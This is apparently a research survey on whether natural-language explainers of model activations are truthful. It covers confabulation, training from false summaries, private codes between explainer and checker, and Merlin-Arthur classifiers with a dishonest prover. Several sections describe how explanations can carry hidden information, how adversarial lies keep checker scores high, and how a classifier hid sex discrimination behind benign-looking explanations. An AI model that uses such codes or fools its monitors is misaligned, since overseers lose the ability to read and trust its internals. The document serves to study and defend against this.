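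For the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took as a sign that the training probably does not reward invention directly. But Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the explanations of open models got worse. They repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B, and tracked an index that combines the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects. Over the course of training, the index's correlation with FVE was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 respectively. Two quantities that both rise during training will be strongly correlated, so these figures show that the text got worse as reconstruction improved, but not that one caused the other.

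The explanations also became more informative. Lek and colleagues paired similar passages, such as one in which Alice lends Bob a book and one in which Bob lends it to Alice. A judge who saw only an explanation was then asked, for example, who lent the book. The judge gave the right answer a higher probability with the passage's own explanation than with the paired passage's, and this gap grew during training. With Anthropic's released explainer for Qwen2.5-7B, a judge who saw only the explanation picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates 98% of the time, yet 92.6% of the claims in the explainer's explanations were unsupported by the passage or contradicted it. For the other three released explainers, that share was between 76% and 83%.

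A claim that the passage does not support may still be true of the activation. For example, if the target model predicts a certain word next, a description may correctly mention that word even though it does not appear in the passage. This could explain some of the unsupported claims, but not the wrong names and quotations that descriptions attribute to the passage itself.

### Starting from false descriptions

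In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how much the finished explanations depend on Claude's initial guesses. They used Anthropic's code to train explainers for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the summaries Claude supplied.

They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. After the first stage of training, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with it. Reinforcement learning then removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. This makes sense because the descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping to tell activations apart.

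In the next experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, for example by comparing a list of shops to the city's merchant networks. Training removed this almost as easily. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. By the end, only 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed any affection for it. Reconstruction training can therefore remove irrelevant text, even when a biased teacher put it there.

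The main experiment used summaries that were false but still relevant. The researchers told Claude to replace each feature with related nonsense. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers then trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor on these false summaries and compared them with a pair trained on normal ones. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the descriptions of 1,000 new passages claim by claim, giving partial credit to partly correct claims. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the passage.

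| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when reconstructing from Claude's summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The explainer trained on false summaries almost caught up with the normal explainer in FVE, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning made this explainer slightly more truthful but cut the normal explainer's share of plausible claims by almost two thirds. Someone who picked the version of the normal explainer with the best reconstruction score would therefore get a less truthful explainer than the initial version.

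The two explainers had different reconstructors, each trained on its own explainer's descriptions. The experiment therefore shows that training for reconstruction does not reliably lead to true descriptions, but it does not show whether the normal reconstructor would accept the false ones. That reconstructor might well reject them. This is one reason to try reconstructors that did not train with the explainer, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does, or to change individual claims and see whether the score changes.

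The researchers tested only one small, fairly old model and used 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic. Their normal explainer reached an FVE of 0.70, while Anthropic's reached 0.75. Larger models may do better. The explainer for Opus 4.6, for instance, makes far more true claims, but its FVE was only 0.61, so a higher FVE did not go with more accurate descriptions in this comparison either. These limits make it hard to predict how often a large system's descriptions will be false. They matter less for soundness, because one example is enough to show that a high FVE does not guarantee a true explanation.

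### How false text can carry information

The researchers suggest two ways in which mostly false descriptions could still produce good reconstructions. One is that a few true words supply most of the information the reconstruction needs. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly. One test passage about exercise broke off mid-word at "exer". The false-start explainer wrongly identified the text as a description of a book, and the normal explainer invented a quotation, but both correctly gave the last token as "exer".

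The last paragraph of a description usually covers this final token, because Claude's instructions for the initial summaries asked for it. *some observations about nla explanations* reports that, with Anthropic's explainer for Gemma 3 12B, deleting the last of three paragraphs increased the reconstruction error much more than deleting the first two together. The researchers who ran the Carthage experiments also trained an explainer on only the last paragraphs of Claude's summaries, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. If this hypothesis is right, a good score mostly confirms what the explanation says about the last token, which a reader who has the passage can already see.

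The other hypothesis is that the false claims themselves carry information because they vary consistently with the input. If the verbalizer tends to write "James" for one kind of male name and "Robert" for another, the reconstructor can learn what each implies about the activation, even if neither name appears in the passage.

An experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B gives this some support. A language model judged about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the explainer's descriptions to be absent from the input. Replacing these specifics with others of the same type lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the general statements about topic and style lowered it by only 0.072. The difference was larger in Anthropic's released explainers, where the FVE fell by 0.394 and 0.103 respectively. The reconstructor therefore depended most on the kind of content that was usually false. But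 the replacements included quotations, which may have contained the final token, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two hypotheses.

The replacement test measures something different from Anthropic's deletion test, in which deleting true claims did more harm than deleting false ones. This may be why the results seem to conflict. Replacing a name adds misleading information rather than just removing information. The replacement test also compared specific claims with general ones, rather than true claims with false ones.

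One of the researchers later trained another explainer to begin by quoting the last 64 tokens of the passage. It invented most of the wording, but reinforcement learning still brought the FVE to 0.67. Some of the invented passages had the right subject, while one that should have quoted Aristophanes on learning from enemies instead discussed friendship in a similar old-fashioned style. Explainers that wrote normal descriptions, false descriptions, descriptions of the last token or invented quotations all finished with an FVE between 0.67 and 0.70, although a reader would learn very different things from each.

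### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues propose a reward that captures more of the information in a description. They show that the usual reward sometimes gives no credit for true information. Suppose an activation is an arrow of length 1 that is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the correct description is "east or west". The reconstructor must output a single arrow. If it chooses east, the squared error is 0 if the activation points east and 4 if it points west, for an average of 2. Without the description, the average is also 2 for any of the four directions, so the description earns no reward.

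The Flow-NLA method also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. For example, if the activation is an arrow and the noisy copy points roughly northeast, the original probably pointed north or east, so the description "east or west" is now enough to identify it as east. The table shows the percentage of claims that the passage contradicted or did not support.

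| Target model | Usual reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations remained about as useful and had fewer writing defects, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues say that a richer reconstruction reward does not guarantee that explanations are supported by the text or faithful to the model's mechanism. The new reward still measures how well a description predicts an activation, so false claims that improve the prediction can be rewarded.

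A more direct repair is to reward accuracy. An unreviewed proposal from the same work as the replacement experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B adds a fact-checking score to the reconstruction reward. The score is the fraction of the description's names and numbers that a program finds in the input text. If a description mentions "Jake" and "17" but only "Jake" is in the text, the score is 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, this score rose from 0.124 to 0.417 on held-out data, while the FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. On this model, at least, accuracy by this measure improved without making reconstruction worse.

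The rise in the fact-checking score is weak evidence by itself, because training rewarded a higher score. A comparison by ten language-model judges is more informative. They preferred the explanations from the new training 83.6% of the time. Explanations from ordinary reconstruction training had won only 54.5% of comparisons with those from before reinforcement learning, which is not clearly better than chance.

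The proposed checker still accepts many false statements. If a passage says that Jake baked 17 cakes, "Jake stole 17 cars" gets a perfect score, because the program matches words and ignores what the description says about them. The explainer could also include one name it predicts with high confidence and make the rest of its claims without names or numbers. The reconstruction reward partly discourages this, since a vague description is less useful for rebuilding the activation. A sounder check would extract every claim and compare its meaning with the passage. A language model could do that, but training would then reward the explainer for exploiting that model's mistakes.

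Comparing claims with the input can also penalize true explanations. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the target model's activation represents "Paris" before the answer begins. An explanation that mentions Paris would be correct, but the fact-checker would mark it as invented because the question doesn't contain the name. Lek and colleagues warn that supervision from the source text could push explanations away from information found only in the activations. That information is the main reason to use such an explainer, since anyone can read the input directly.

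A checker would need evidence from the model itself to test claims about what the model is planning or believes. It could change the prompt in a way that should affect the supposed plan, or steer the model and compare the result with the effect of edits from unrelated prompts, as in the math experiment. Each claim would take several extra runs of the target model to test, and training produces several descriptions of every activation, so it may be more practical to test a sample of descriptions after training. The explainer would then have had no chance to learn to pass the tests.

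## Private codes between an explainer and its checker

A reconstruction score grades a whole description, so a high score does not show which of its claims are true. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto tests each claim separately by changing it and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. The paper also examines how an explainer and a reconstructor that train together can develop a private code, in which a false word reliably gives the reconstructor information that no other reader would get from it.

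### Grounded claims and true claims

The audit uses a rescaled score. Let cos(ĥ, h) be the cosine similarity between the reconstruction ĥ and the original activation h. The floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations they do not belong to. Then

r̃ = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than a mismatched pair scores 0. To test a claim c in a description z, a language model flips c to an alternative and changes nothing else. For example, "Mia is at the market" might become "Mia is at the harbor". The claim's grounding is the resulting drop in the score:

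Δr̃(c) = r̃(z) − r̃(z with c flipped)

A claim counts as grounded if the drop in score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05. The reconstruction depends on a grounded claim, but the claim may still be false. In Dingeto's experiments with made-up stories, some grounded claims are true and others false, and the same holds for ungrounded claims. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The table gives the drop in score for four words from descriptions of an activation taken before the juggling.

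| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "forest" (0.32) | "market" (0.10) |
| Not grounded | "Mia" (0.01) | "shell" (0.00) |

"Mia", "market" and "shell" come from one description, which scored 0.94. Its reconstruction hardly depended on the correct name but did depend on the wrong place. "Forest" comes from a description of a target model that Dingeto trained differently, as explained below.

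### 1,517 claims from a released explainer

Dingeto audited a publicly released explainer for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary web text. Its descriptions scored 0.84. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims in them, and only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05.

The edits themselves had to be checked. The first language model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. Most of the invalid edits also changed text around the claim, and these extra changes made grounding look about seven times as common as it was. The published figures use another model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

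The general meaning of the descriptions seems to account for most of the score. Paraphrasing the descriptions lowered the score only from 0.84 to 0.75, but masking their content words lowered it to 0.04. Many of the specific facts may not have been in the activations. Probes recovered them with an accuracy of about 6% after correction for guessing, compared with about 18% for the gist. This limits how much selecting among descriptions can help. When an outside judge picked the most truthful of five, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

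Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the reconstruction responds too weakly to reveal every claim it depends on. In a control experiment, when the activation did encode a topic, the test recovered it only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the real share would be about 7.5%. This estimate is rough because the control used a different procedure and tested for a topic rather than a specific fact.

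Flipping claims one at a time can also hide their combined effect. In the replacement experiment described earlier, changing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description together made the reconstruction much worse. Both results can hold if, for example, a description contains 20 specific claims and each flip lowers the score by 0.015. None of the claims would then count as grounded, but flipping them all could lower the score by 0.3. The audit therefore shows that a single false claim usually lowers the explainer's score very little, but it does not show that the other 98% of claims are irrelevant to the reconstruction.

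Kevin Denamganaï reached a similar conclusion with a released explainer for the same model in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. A language model made one claim in each description false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright", and the reconstructor processed both versions. The original gave the better reconstruction in 60.2% of comparisons, but with only 35 conversations the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is consistent with chance. When compared with descriptions of other conversations, the original gave the better reconstruction in all 320 cases. A false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so an explainer would be penalized about 30 times as much for rephrasing a description as for adding the falsehood.

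The 60.2% is weaker evidence than it looks because Denamganaï assumed that the explainer's original claims were true. Lek and colleagues' results for this model suggest that they were often false. If so, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, and even a perfect checker would have had no basis for choosing the original.

### False words that carry information

With ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a false claim is a mistake or part of a code. Dingeto therefore trained small models on stories made from templates, so that the truth about every activation was known in advance. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, all chosen at random from short lists. The activation is taken after the first three but before the last two, so it can contain the name, place and object but not the activity or ending. A second template, about customers in a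 marketplace, works in much the same way.

An explainer and a reconstructor then trained together in the usual way, starting from correct descriptions. They developed codes in all five runs, three with stories and two with the marketplace. Among the affected claims, the share that was grounded exceeded the share that was true by 0.30 to 0.80. The problem was not visible in the average reconstruction scores, which were between 0.71 and 0.86.

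The description of Mia's story also said that she would go on to paint. Flipping "paint" lowered the score by 0.14, more than flipping any other word in the description, although the activation could not contain the activity. This makes sense if the word conveys something else. The explainer has to name an activity, and nothing in the activation determines which, so it can use the choice as a code. A choice among eight activities can convey up to three bits, and identifying one of the twelve places takes about 3.6. The activity could therefore almost replace the place name, while a reader who doesn't know the code would learn only that Mia would go on to paint.

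Missing information does not fully explain the codes. In the marketplace stories, probes could read some details from the activations 55% to 72% of the time, but the explainer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. Ordinary reconstruction training produced this behavior without any reward for misleading a reader. Dingeto notes that CycleGAN, a system trained to turn pictures into another style and back, was already hiding information in its pictures in 2017.

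### Changing the reconstructor

If the explainer and reconstructor share a private code, a reconstructor that never trained with that explainer should not be able to use it. Dingeto trained a new reconstructor without showing it any of the original pair's descriptions and repeated the audit. In the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, whereas a reconstructor that was simply worse should have lost grounding on those too.

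The overall score also fell, by 0.17 to 0.38. The size of this fall is a useful measure of how much the original score depended on that particular checker. In another version of the test, the independent reconstructor learned from descriptions with different sentence patterns and a different order of facts. The results changed by only about 0.05, which suggests that the reconstructor wasn't relying on a shared template.

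The swap can still miss a code that both reconstructors learned from the same source. For example, Claude's false summaries in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* may have carried information about the text, and a second reconstructor trained on them would learn to use it too. The false claims would then stay grounded after the swap. An auditor who checked only for grounding would wrongly clear them, so the auditor also has to check whether the claims are true.

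Released explainers show less sign of private codes. Denamganaï used a model that took no part in the training to reword 60 descriptions without changing their meaning. The median rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as replacing the description with one of a different conversation did. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, which Denamganaï attributes to a shared convention about word order. But word order matters in ordinary English too, so the shuffled text may have lost some of its meaning. About 5% of the rewordings moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, and the reason is not clear from reading them.

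In another experiment, descriptions from one model's explainer were passed to a different model's reconstructor. Denamganaï reports that Audrey Anurin found this worsened reconstruction by the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Part of that improvement is therefore specific to the original pair of explainer and reconstructor. This isn't necessarily because they share a code, since the two target models may represent the same text differently.

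### Rewarding the explainer for passing the audit

An obvious fix is to reward the explainer for grounded claims. Dingeto tried this on the released explainer, both by sampling several descriptions and training on the most grounded ones, and by using reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the reward. The table shows the share of claims that an independent audit found grounded at each of three thresholds.

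| Explainer | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Trained on selected descriptions | 4.6% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Each of the differences could be due to chance. The reward scored clauses, while the audit scored individual claims, and the explainer could decide how to divide its claims into clauses. Suppose a description has four clauses with one claim each, and only one claim is grounded. If the reward is the share of grounded clauses, it is 25%. If the explainer merges everything into one long clause, that clause counts as grounded and the reward rises to 100%, but still only one of the four claims is grounded. Dingeto analyzed the text and attributes the gains to this sort of merging and repackaging.

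The audit could expose this because it counted differently from the reward. Training on the audit would remove that advantage and create a worse problem. Grounding doesn't require truth, so a private code, which consists of false claims that the reconstruction depends on, would earn the full reward. To prevent this, the reward would also have to depend on whether the claims are true, and outside a synthetic setting someone would have to label them.

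Denamganaï proposes training explanations to favor a true account over a similar false one. This is closer to what a reader wants, but it requires knowing which account is true. The false accounts used in training would also have to cover the mistakes that matter, since the explainer could learn to rule out those accounts and still make other mistakes.

### Pulling activations towards their reconstructions

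Dingeto also tried changing the target model so that its activations moved closer to their reconstructions. This erased information at every strength tested, though the approach seems reasonable if the goal is a model whose activations are easy to describe.

Suppose, for example, that an activation is (3, 2), where the first number encodes the topic and the second encodes the place. The description conveys only the topic, so the reconstruction is (3, 0). Training can bring the activation closer to the reconstruction by moving it to (3, 1). Their cosine similarity then rises from 0.83 to 0.95, even though the description hasn't improved. The model's activation now carries less information about the place, and more training in the same direction would remove that information altogether.

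Newly trained probes couldn't recover the lost details either, so the model had not stored them in another form. It still predicted text as well as before. Someone who looked only at the reconstruction score and the model's performance would have thought the repair had worked.

### Training the target model to be readable

The repair that did work, called RECAP, also changes the target model, but it uses facts from outside the autoencoder. Before training, the developer chooses some content that should stay readable, such as whether certain words appeared recently in the text. Small linear predictors, called heads, try to read this content from the model's activations, and the target model trains with them:

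total loss = language-modeling loss + w · loss of the heads

The weight w determines how much readability counts. If the heads can't tell whether "compass" appeared, the loss rises, and training adjusts both the heads and the target model. The correct answers come from the text, so the model can't lower this part of the loss by erasing the information. It could do that when the target was its own reconstruction.

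The heads have to train alongside the model because the way it represents information keeps changing. Dingeto found that probes fitted at one point in training fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further steps. The information was still there, and a simple correction fitted on about 7,000 pairs of old and new activations made the probes work again.

The heads and the target model could also learn a private code that doesn't reflect readable content, so Dingeto measures success with new probes, trained separately afterwards, instead of the heads. This precaution proved necessary when the method had to keep 512 words readable. Most of these words are absent from any given passage, so the heads achieved a low loss by always predicting "absent". The training looked successful, but the new probes showed that nothing had become readable. Giving more weight to the cases in which a word is present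 solved the problem.

With the synthetic stories, RECAP made the chosen details perfectly readable to new probes while raising the model's prediction loss by 0.001 nats, which means the model gives the correct next word about 0.1% less probability. New explainers trained on these models stated the chosen details correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs. The explainers still made up the activity and the ending, which the activation could not contain. In one run, all 1,200 claims about the name, place and object were true, but 706 of the 800 claims about the activity and ending were false.

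Dingeto argues that codes can't form because the heads read the activation directly, without text in between. That explains why the heads have no code, but the explainer and the reconstructor still communicate through text. Perhaps a code is less useful to them once the true content is easy to read. However, choosing even one of the three details for RECAP prevented codes about the other two, and Dingeto did not identify a mechanism for this.

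### Results on Pythia-160M

The larger test used Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Dingeto trained it with RECAP for another 500 million tokens and made 64 common content words readable. This raised the model's loss by an estimated 0.010 nats, which means about 1% less probability for the correct next token, but the uncertainty range includes zero. Keeping 512 words readable raised the loss by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which corresponds to 13% to 18% less probability.

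Probes for the 64 words reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a passage containing the word than to one without it, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect probe would get 1.

The descriptions improved much less. A new explainer was correct on 44% of the words it named, compared with 6% without RECAP. At the lowest threshold, 78% of its word claims were grounded, so at least about a third were grounded but false. Some of these may be private codes, so the clean result from the synthetic stories did not carry over. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth helped. A probe on the same activation, set to find words at the same rate as the explainer, was right about 80% of the time.

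Dingeto therefore recommends using the explainer to propose claims and the probes to check them. On the RECAP model, a probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on the ordinary model. But the probes can check only the chosen words. If a description says that a passage mentions a compass because the model expects someone to get lost, the probes can check the claim about the compass but not the reason given for it.

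### Lies chosen to keep the score high

Dingeto then tested both checks against an adversary that edits a finished description by replacing a word that appeared in the text with one of the 64 words that didn't. A random replacement lowered the reconstruction score by 0.173 on average. When the adversary tried all the available words and kept the one with the best score, the drop was only 0.022, about 87% smaller. The adversary searched at most a few dozen candidates, far fewer than an explainer tries during training.

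The adversary cannot change the activation, which exists before anyone writes the description. A probe that reads the activation is therefore harder to fool than a score that depends on the text. The table gives the probes' AUC for separating words that were present from the adversary's false ones.

| How the adversary chose the false word | With RECAP | Without RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.993 | 0.729 |
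| Closest in meaning | 0.971 | 0.635 |
| Best reconstruction score | 0.952 | 0.508 |
| Most likely to fool the probe, with almost no loss of score | 0.909 | 0.242 |

Reading the activation isn't enough by itself, because the probes on the ordinary model did no better than guessing against the best-scoring lies. The last row assumes that the adversary knows the probe, which Dingeto treats as a worst case outside the intended use. Even then, at a setting where 90% of its warnings were correct, the RECAP probe still caught 70% of the lies, compared with 86% in the row above.

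The protection did not extend to other words, so an adversary that knows which content is covered can lie about something else. For 64 slightly less common words that RECAP had not made readable, the AUC with random lies was 0.66 on the RECAP model and 0.70 on the ordinary model.

These tests also kept the target model fixed. A model trained to fool the probe could change its activations, which would give the adversary some control over the signal the probe reads.

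### What the repair requires

RECAP needs correct labels for whatever it is supposed to make readable. These are easy to get for words in the text, but nobody has reliable labels for what an ordinary model plans or believes. A developer could get labels by training models with known hidden goals, but would have to hope that other models represent their goals the same way.

RECAP also explains a different model from the one the developer started with, because it cannot make an existing model readable without further training. It therefore can't help someone investigate why a deployed model behaved strangely. The readability also has to be maintained. When Dingeto continued training Pythia without the heads, most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps. Using the heads at every tenth step preserved most of it.

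Probes may also read content that the model doesn't use. Changing the activation at the point where RECAP's probes read it had almost no effect on the model's behavior, so RECAP shows what an activation contains but not what the model uses. For example, given the description "This state responds to apologies and makes the model soften bad news" (adapted from Šekrst and Geld), RECAP's probes could verify the first half but not the second.

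Most of Dingeto's larger experiments used a single random seed, and 160 million parameters is tiny for a language model. The drop in performance for 512 words suggests that the size of the activation may limit the amount of readable content. If so, larger models could hold more of it, but nobody has tested this.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) improves the explainer and leaves the target model unchanged. Its extensions let the explainer use activations from several layers and positions, and they reduce false claims. The explainer is tested on tasks such as detecting whether a misleading hint influenced a model or whether the model silently made something up. Results on all the tests improved early in training, but longer training made some of the auditing results worse. A developer could stop training when the audit results peak instead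 of when reconstruction is best. The developer would then be using the audit to select an explainer, and would need to test the final one on audit tasks not used to choose it.

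## A classifier trained against a dishonest explainer

Private codes can also develop when an explanation is only a few words or pixels from the input. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2024), Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues try to prevent this by training a classifier with both an honest and a dishonest explainer. They first published the method in 2022, with a theorem about how informative the resulting explanations must be.

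The names come from a protocol in the theory of interactive proofs. Arthur, the classifier, sees only a few features of each input, such as one patch of an image, and answers with a class or "Don't know". Merlin and Morgana both see the whole input. Merlin picks features that help Arthur find the right class, while Morgana picks features that lead Arthur to a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them sent the features. Morgana can mislead Arthur only with features that are really in the input.

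### How Morgana breaks a private code

Suppose every image in a dataset shows sea, sky and either a boat or an island, with equal numbers of each. Merlin may show Arthur one patch of each image. The two could agree on a code in which a patch of sea means "boat" and a patch of sky means "island". Arthur would classify every image correctly, but a human reader would learn nothing from the patches, since every image contains both sea and sky.

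Morgana can exploit this code by showing Arthur the sky from a boat image. Arthur can protect itself by answering "Don't know" to both sea and sky, but then Merlin's patches no longer help. Merlin then has to show the boat or the island itself, and Morgana can't find a patch of island in a boat image.

Arthur's training objective makes the code costly:

L = (1 − γ) · L_Merlin + γ · L_Morgana

L_Merlin is −log of the probability that Arthur assigns to the right class when given Merlin's features. L_Morgana is −log of the total probability that Arthur assigns to the right class and "Don't know" when given Morgana's. Arthur and Merlin train to minimize their losses, and Morgana trains to maximize L_Morgana. The weight γ determines how much Arthur is penalized for being fooled. The table uses γ = 0.67 and assumes that Arthur always assigns 98% probability to one answer and 1% to each of the other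 two.

| Strategy | With Merlin's patch | With Morgana's patch | Arthur's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea means boat, sky means island | always right | always wrong | 2.63 |
| Arthur abstains on sea and sky | always abstains | always abstains | 1.53 |
| Merlin shows the boat or the island | always right | never wrong | 0.01 |

Without Morgana (γ = 0), the code and the honest strategy would both have a loss of 0.02, so training would not favor honesty. Wäldchen and colleagues found the same problem with images of handwritten digits. When they trained Merlin and Arthur alone, Arthur made few errors even though the pixels it saw were uninformative. When they added Morgana, their measure of this cheating fell to zero, but Arthur made more errors if Merlin could show only a few pixels.

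### A lower bound on how informative the features are

Completeness here is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's features, and the soundness error is the share on which Morgana gets Arthur to name a wrong class. Both are easy to measure on test data. This soundness is weaker than a guarantee against every possible prover, because it is a rate over inputs and depends on how well one particular Morgana misleads Arthur.

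Wäldchen and colleagues use the average precision to measure whether the features are informative, which neither number does directly. If Merlin picks features from a random input, the average precision is the probability that another random input containing the same features belongs to the same class. It is 0.5 for patches of sea and 1 for patches of boat. It is hard to measure in realistic data, since a patch large enough to identify a class will rarely occur twice.

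The theorem derives a lower bound on precision from the two measurable numbers. If Arthur is right on at least 1 − ε_c of the inputs in each class with Merlin's features, and Morgana fools it on at most ε_s of them, then

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s/B), where k = κ/α

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one. The other two quantities describe what could go wrong. κ measures a particular kind of correlation between features, and α measures how well Morgana searches compared with Merlin.

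Suppose the classes are equally large, Arthur is right 95% of the time with Merlin, and Morgana fools it 1% of the time. The precision also limits how much information the features carry about the class, which can be at most 1 bit.

| κ/α | Precision is at least | Information is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 bits |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.40 bits |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0 bits |

The same test results therefore support either a strong guarantee or none, depending on two numbers that the test doesn't measure. With 10,000 test inputs, sampling error also means that the true error rates could each be about 0.015 higher than the measured ones, at 95% confidence. If κ/α is 10, allowing for this lowers the bound from 0.85 to 0.72.

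The theorem covers only problems with two classes in which the input determines the right class. But it doesn't require any of the three players to be optimal or their training to have converged, so one can stop training at any point, measure the error rates and apply the bound.

### Features that are misleading only as a group

The correlation κ matters because features can identify a class collectively even if each one is uninformative. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with 14 images. In one class, six images each show a different fish, and the seventh shows six different fruits. In the other class, six images each show one of those fruits, and the seventh shows all six fish.

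Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy works on 12 of the 14 images, and Morgana can exploit it only on the other two, so both error rates are 1/7. But each fish appears once in each class, so a reader can't infer the class from a particular fish, and the precision is 0.5.

Here κ is 6, because the fish are spread over six images in one class and concentrated in a single image in the other. The formula gives a lower bound of 0.36, which is correct but not very useful. Someone who assumed κ was 1 would calculate a bound of 0.71, which is higher than the actual precision of 0.5. With 99 kinds of fish and fruit instead of six, Arthur would be right 99% of the time with Merlin and wrong only 1% of the time with Morgana, and the precision would still be 0.5.

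κ can never exceed the number of possible features in one input. This is a useful limit if Merlin has to choose a square patch of fixed size, but if it may choose any set of pixels, the number of possible features grows exponentially with the size of the image. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't currently confirm that κ is small for a given dataset.

### When Morgana cannot find what Merlin finds

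Morgana only has to find the misleading features that Merlin uses. When one occurs in an input of the other class, Morgana has to find it about as often as Merlin finds it in the right class. The ratio of these two success rates is α.

For small inputs, Morgana can try everything. The census data that Wäldchen and colleagues use has 14 features per person, and there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them. This is impossible with images, and they constructed an example in which Morgana's search fails badly. Each image in one class has only a few nonzero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number. Each of these images has a counterpart in the other class that contains the same pixels among many others. Merlin can easily show Arthur the nonzero pixels of the sparse image, and Arthur can check their sum. To fool Arthur with the counterpart, Morgana has to find a set of pixels with the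 right sum among all the others, which is an NP-hard problem. Arthur would classify perfectly and Morgana would hardly ever succeed, yet the pixels shown for the first class would be uninformative.

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require classifiers of this kind for decisions such as hiring, and that an auditor could then test them with a separate Morgana. The auditor doesn't have to trust the company's Morgana, but needs a search about as powerful as the company's Merlin.

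### Trying to hide discrimination

They tested this use on the census data. They trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin show one fact about each person, and penalized Merlin for showing the person's sex. When they ignored soundness, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women. Arthur could then discriminate by sex while the explanations seemed to be about qualifications and effort.

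When soundness had to be at least 90%, the same penalty no longer kept Merlin from showing the person's sex. With a penalty about three times as large, Merlin hid it again, but Arthur was right only 45% of the time and the discrimination stopped.

For comparison, they trained ordinary networks to hide their use of sex from six common attribution methods, one network per method. Each network still predicted sex with more than 98% accuracy, and none of the methods highlighted sex strongly. Networks without access to a person's sex reached only 75%.

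The result depended on removing marital status and relationship from the data. When these were available, Arthur was right 71% of the time under the larger penalty, mostly because Merlin showed the relationship (which can be "husband" or "wife"). This doesn't violate the theorem, because the relationship is informative about sex. An auditor would still have to decide whether using it amounts to discrimination.

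The bound was tested on pairs of handwritten digits, which are simple enough that the same small set of pixels recurs in several images. The measured precision never fell below the bound calculated by assuming that κ and α are moderate. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels, but much too low when it could show only a few. This is some evidence for the assumption, but only for very simple images.

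### How hard it is to collude

Even if a dataset contains groups of features like the fish and fruit, Merlin and Arthur still have to find them. Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, studies how hard this is when they collude to reach the completeness and soundness an auditor demands while using features that are as uninformative as possible.

Every uninformative feature also occurs in some inputs outside the class, where Morgana could use it. The colluders therefore want many such features that all occur in the same few outside inputs. Wäldchen shows that finding them is at least as hard as finding the group of k people in a social network with the most friendships among them, which is NP-hard. Each person corresponds to an outside input, and each friendship to an uninformative feature. If an additional conjecture about such networks holds, no efficient method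 can guarantee a result within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the best possible deception, where m is the number of possible features.

That factor grows slowly, reaching only 10 with 100 million possible features. The result is also about the worst case, so a particular dataset may be much easier to exploit. Wäldchen acknowledges both limits and says the result doesn't yet rule out deceptive selection. His claim that the exchanged features will be "far from uninformative" seems stronger than the proof supports. The proof also concerns finding deceptive features in existing data, but a company that supplies the data might be able to plant them.

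He also makes a more practical argument. Merlin and Arthur have to learn their code from training data, and it has to work on new test data. A complicated code based on arbitrary sets of pixels probably wouldn't generalize.

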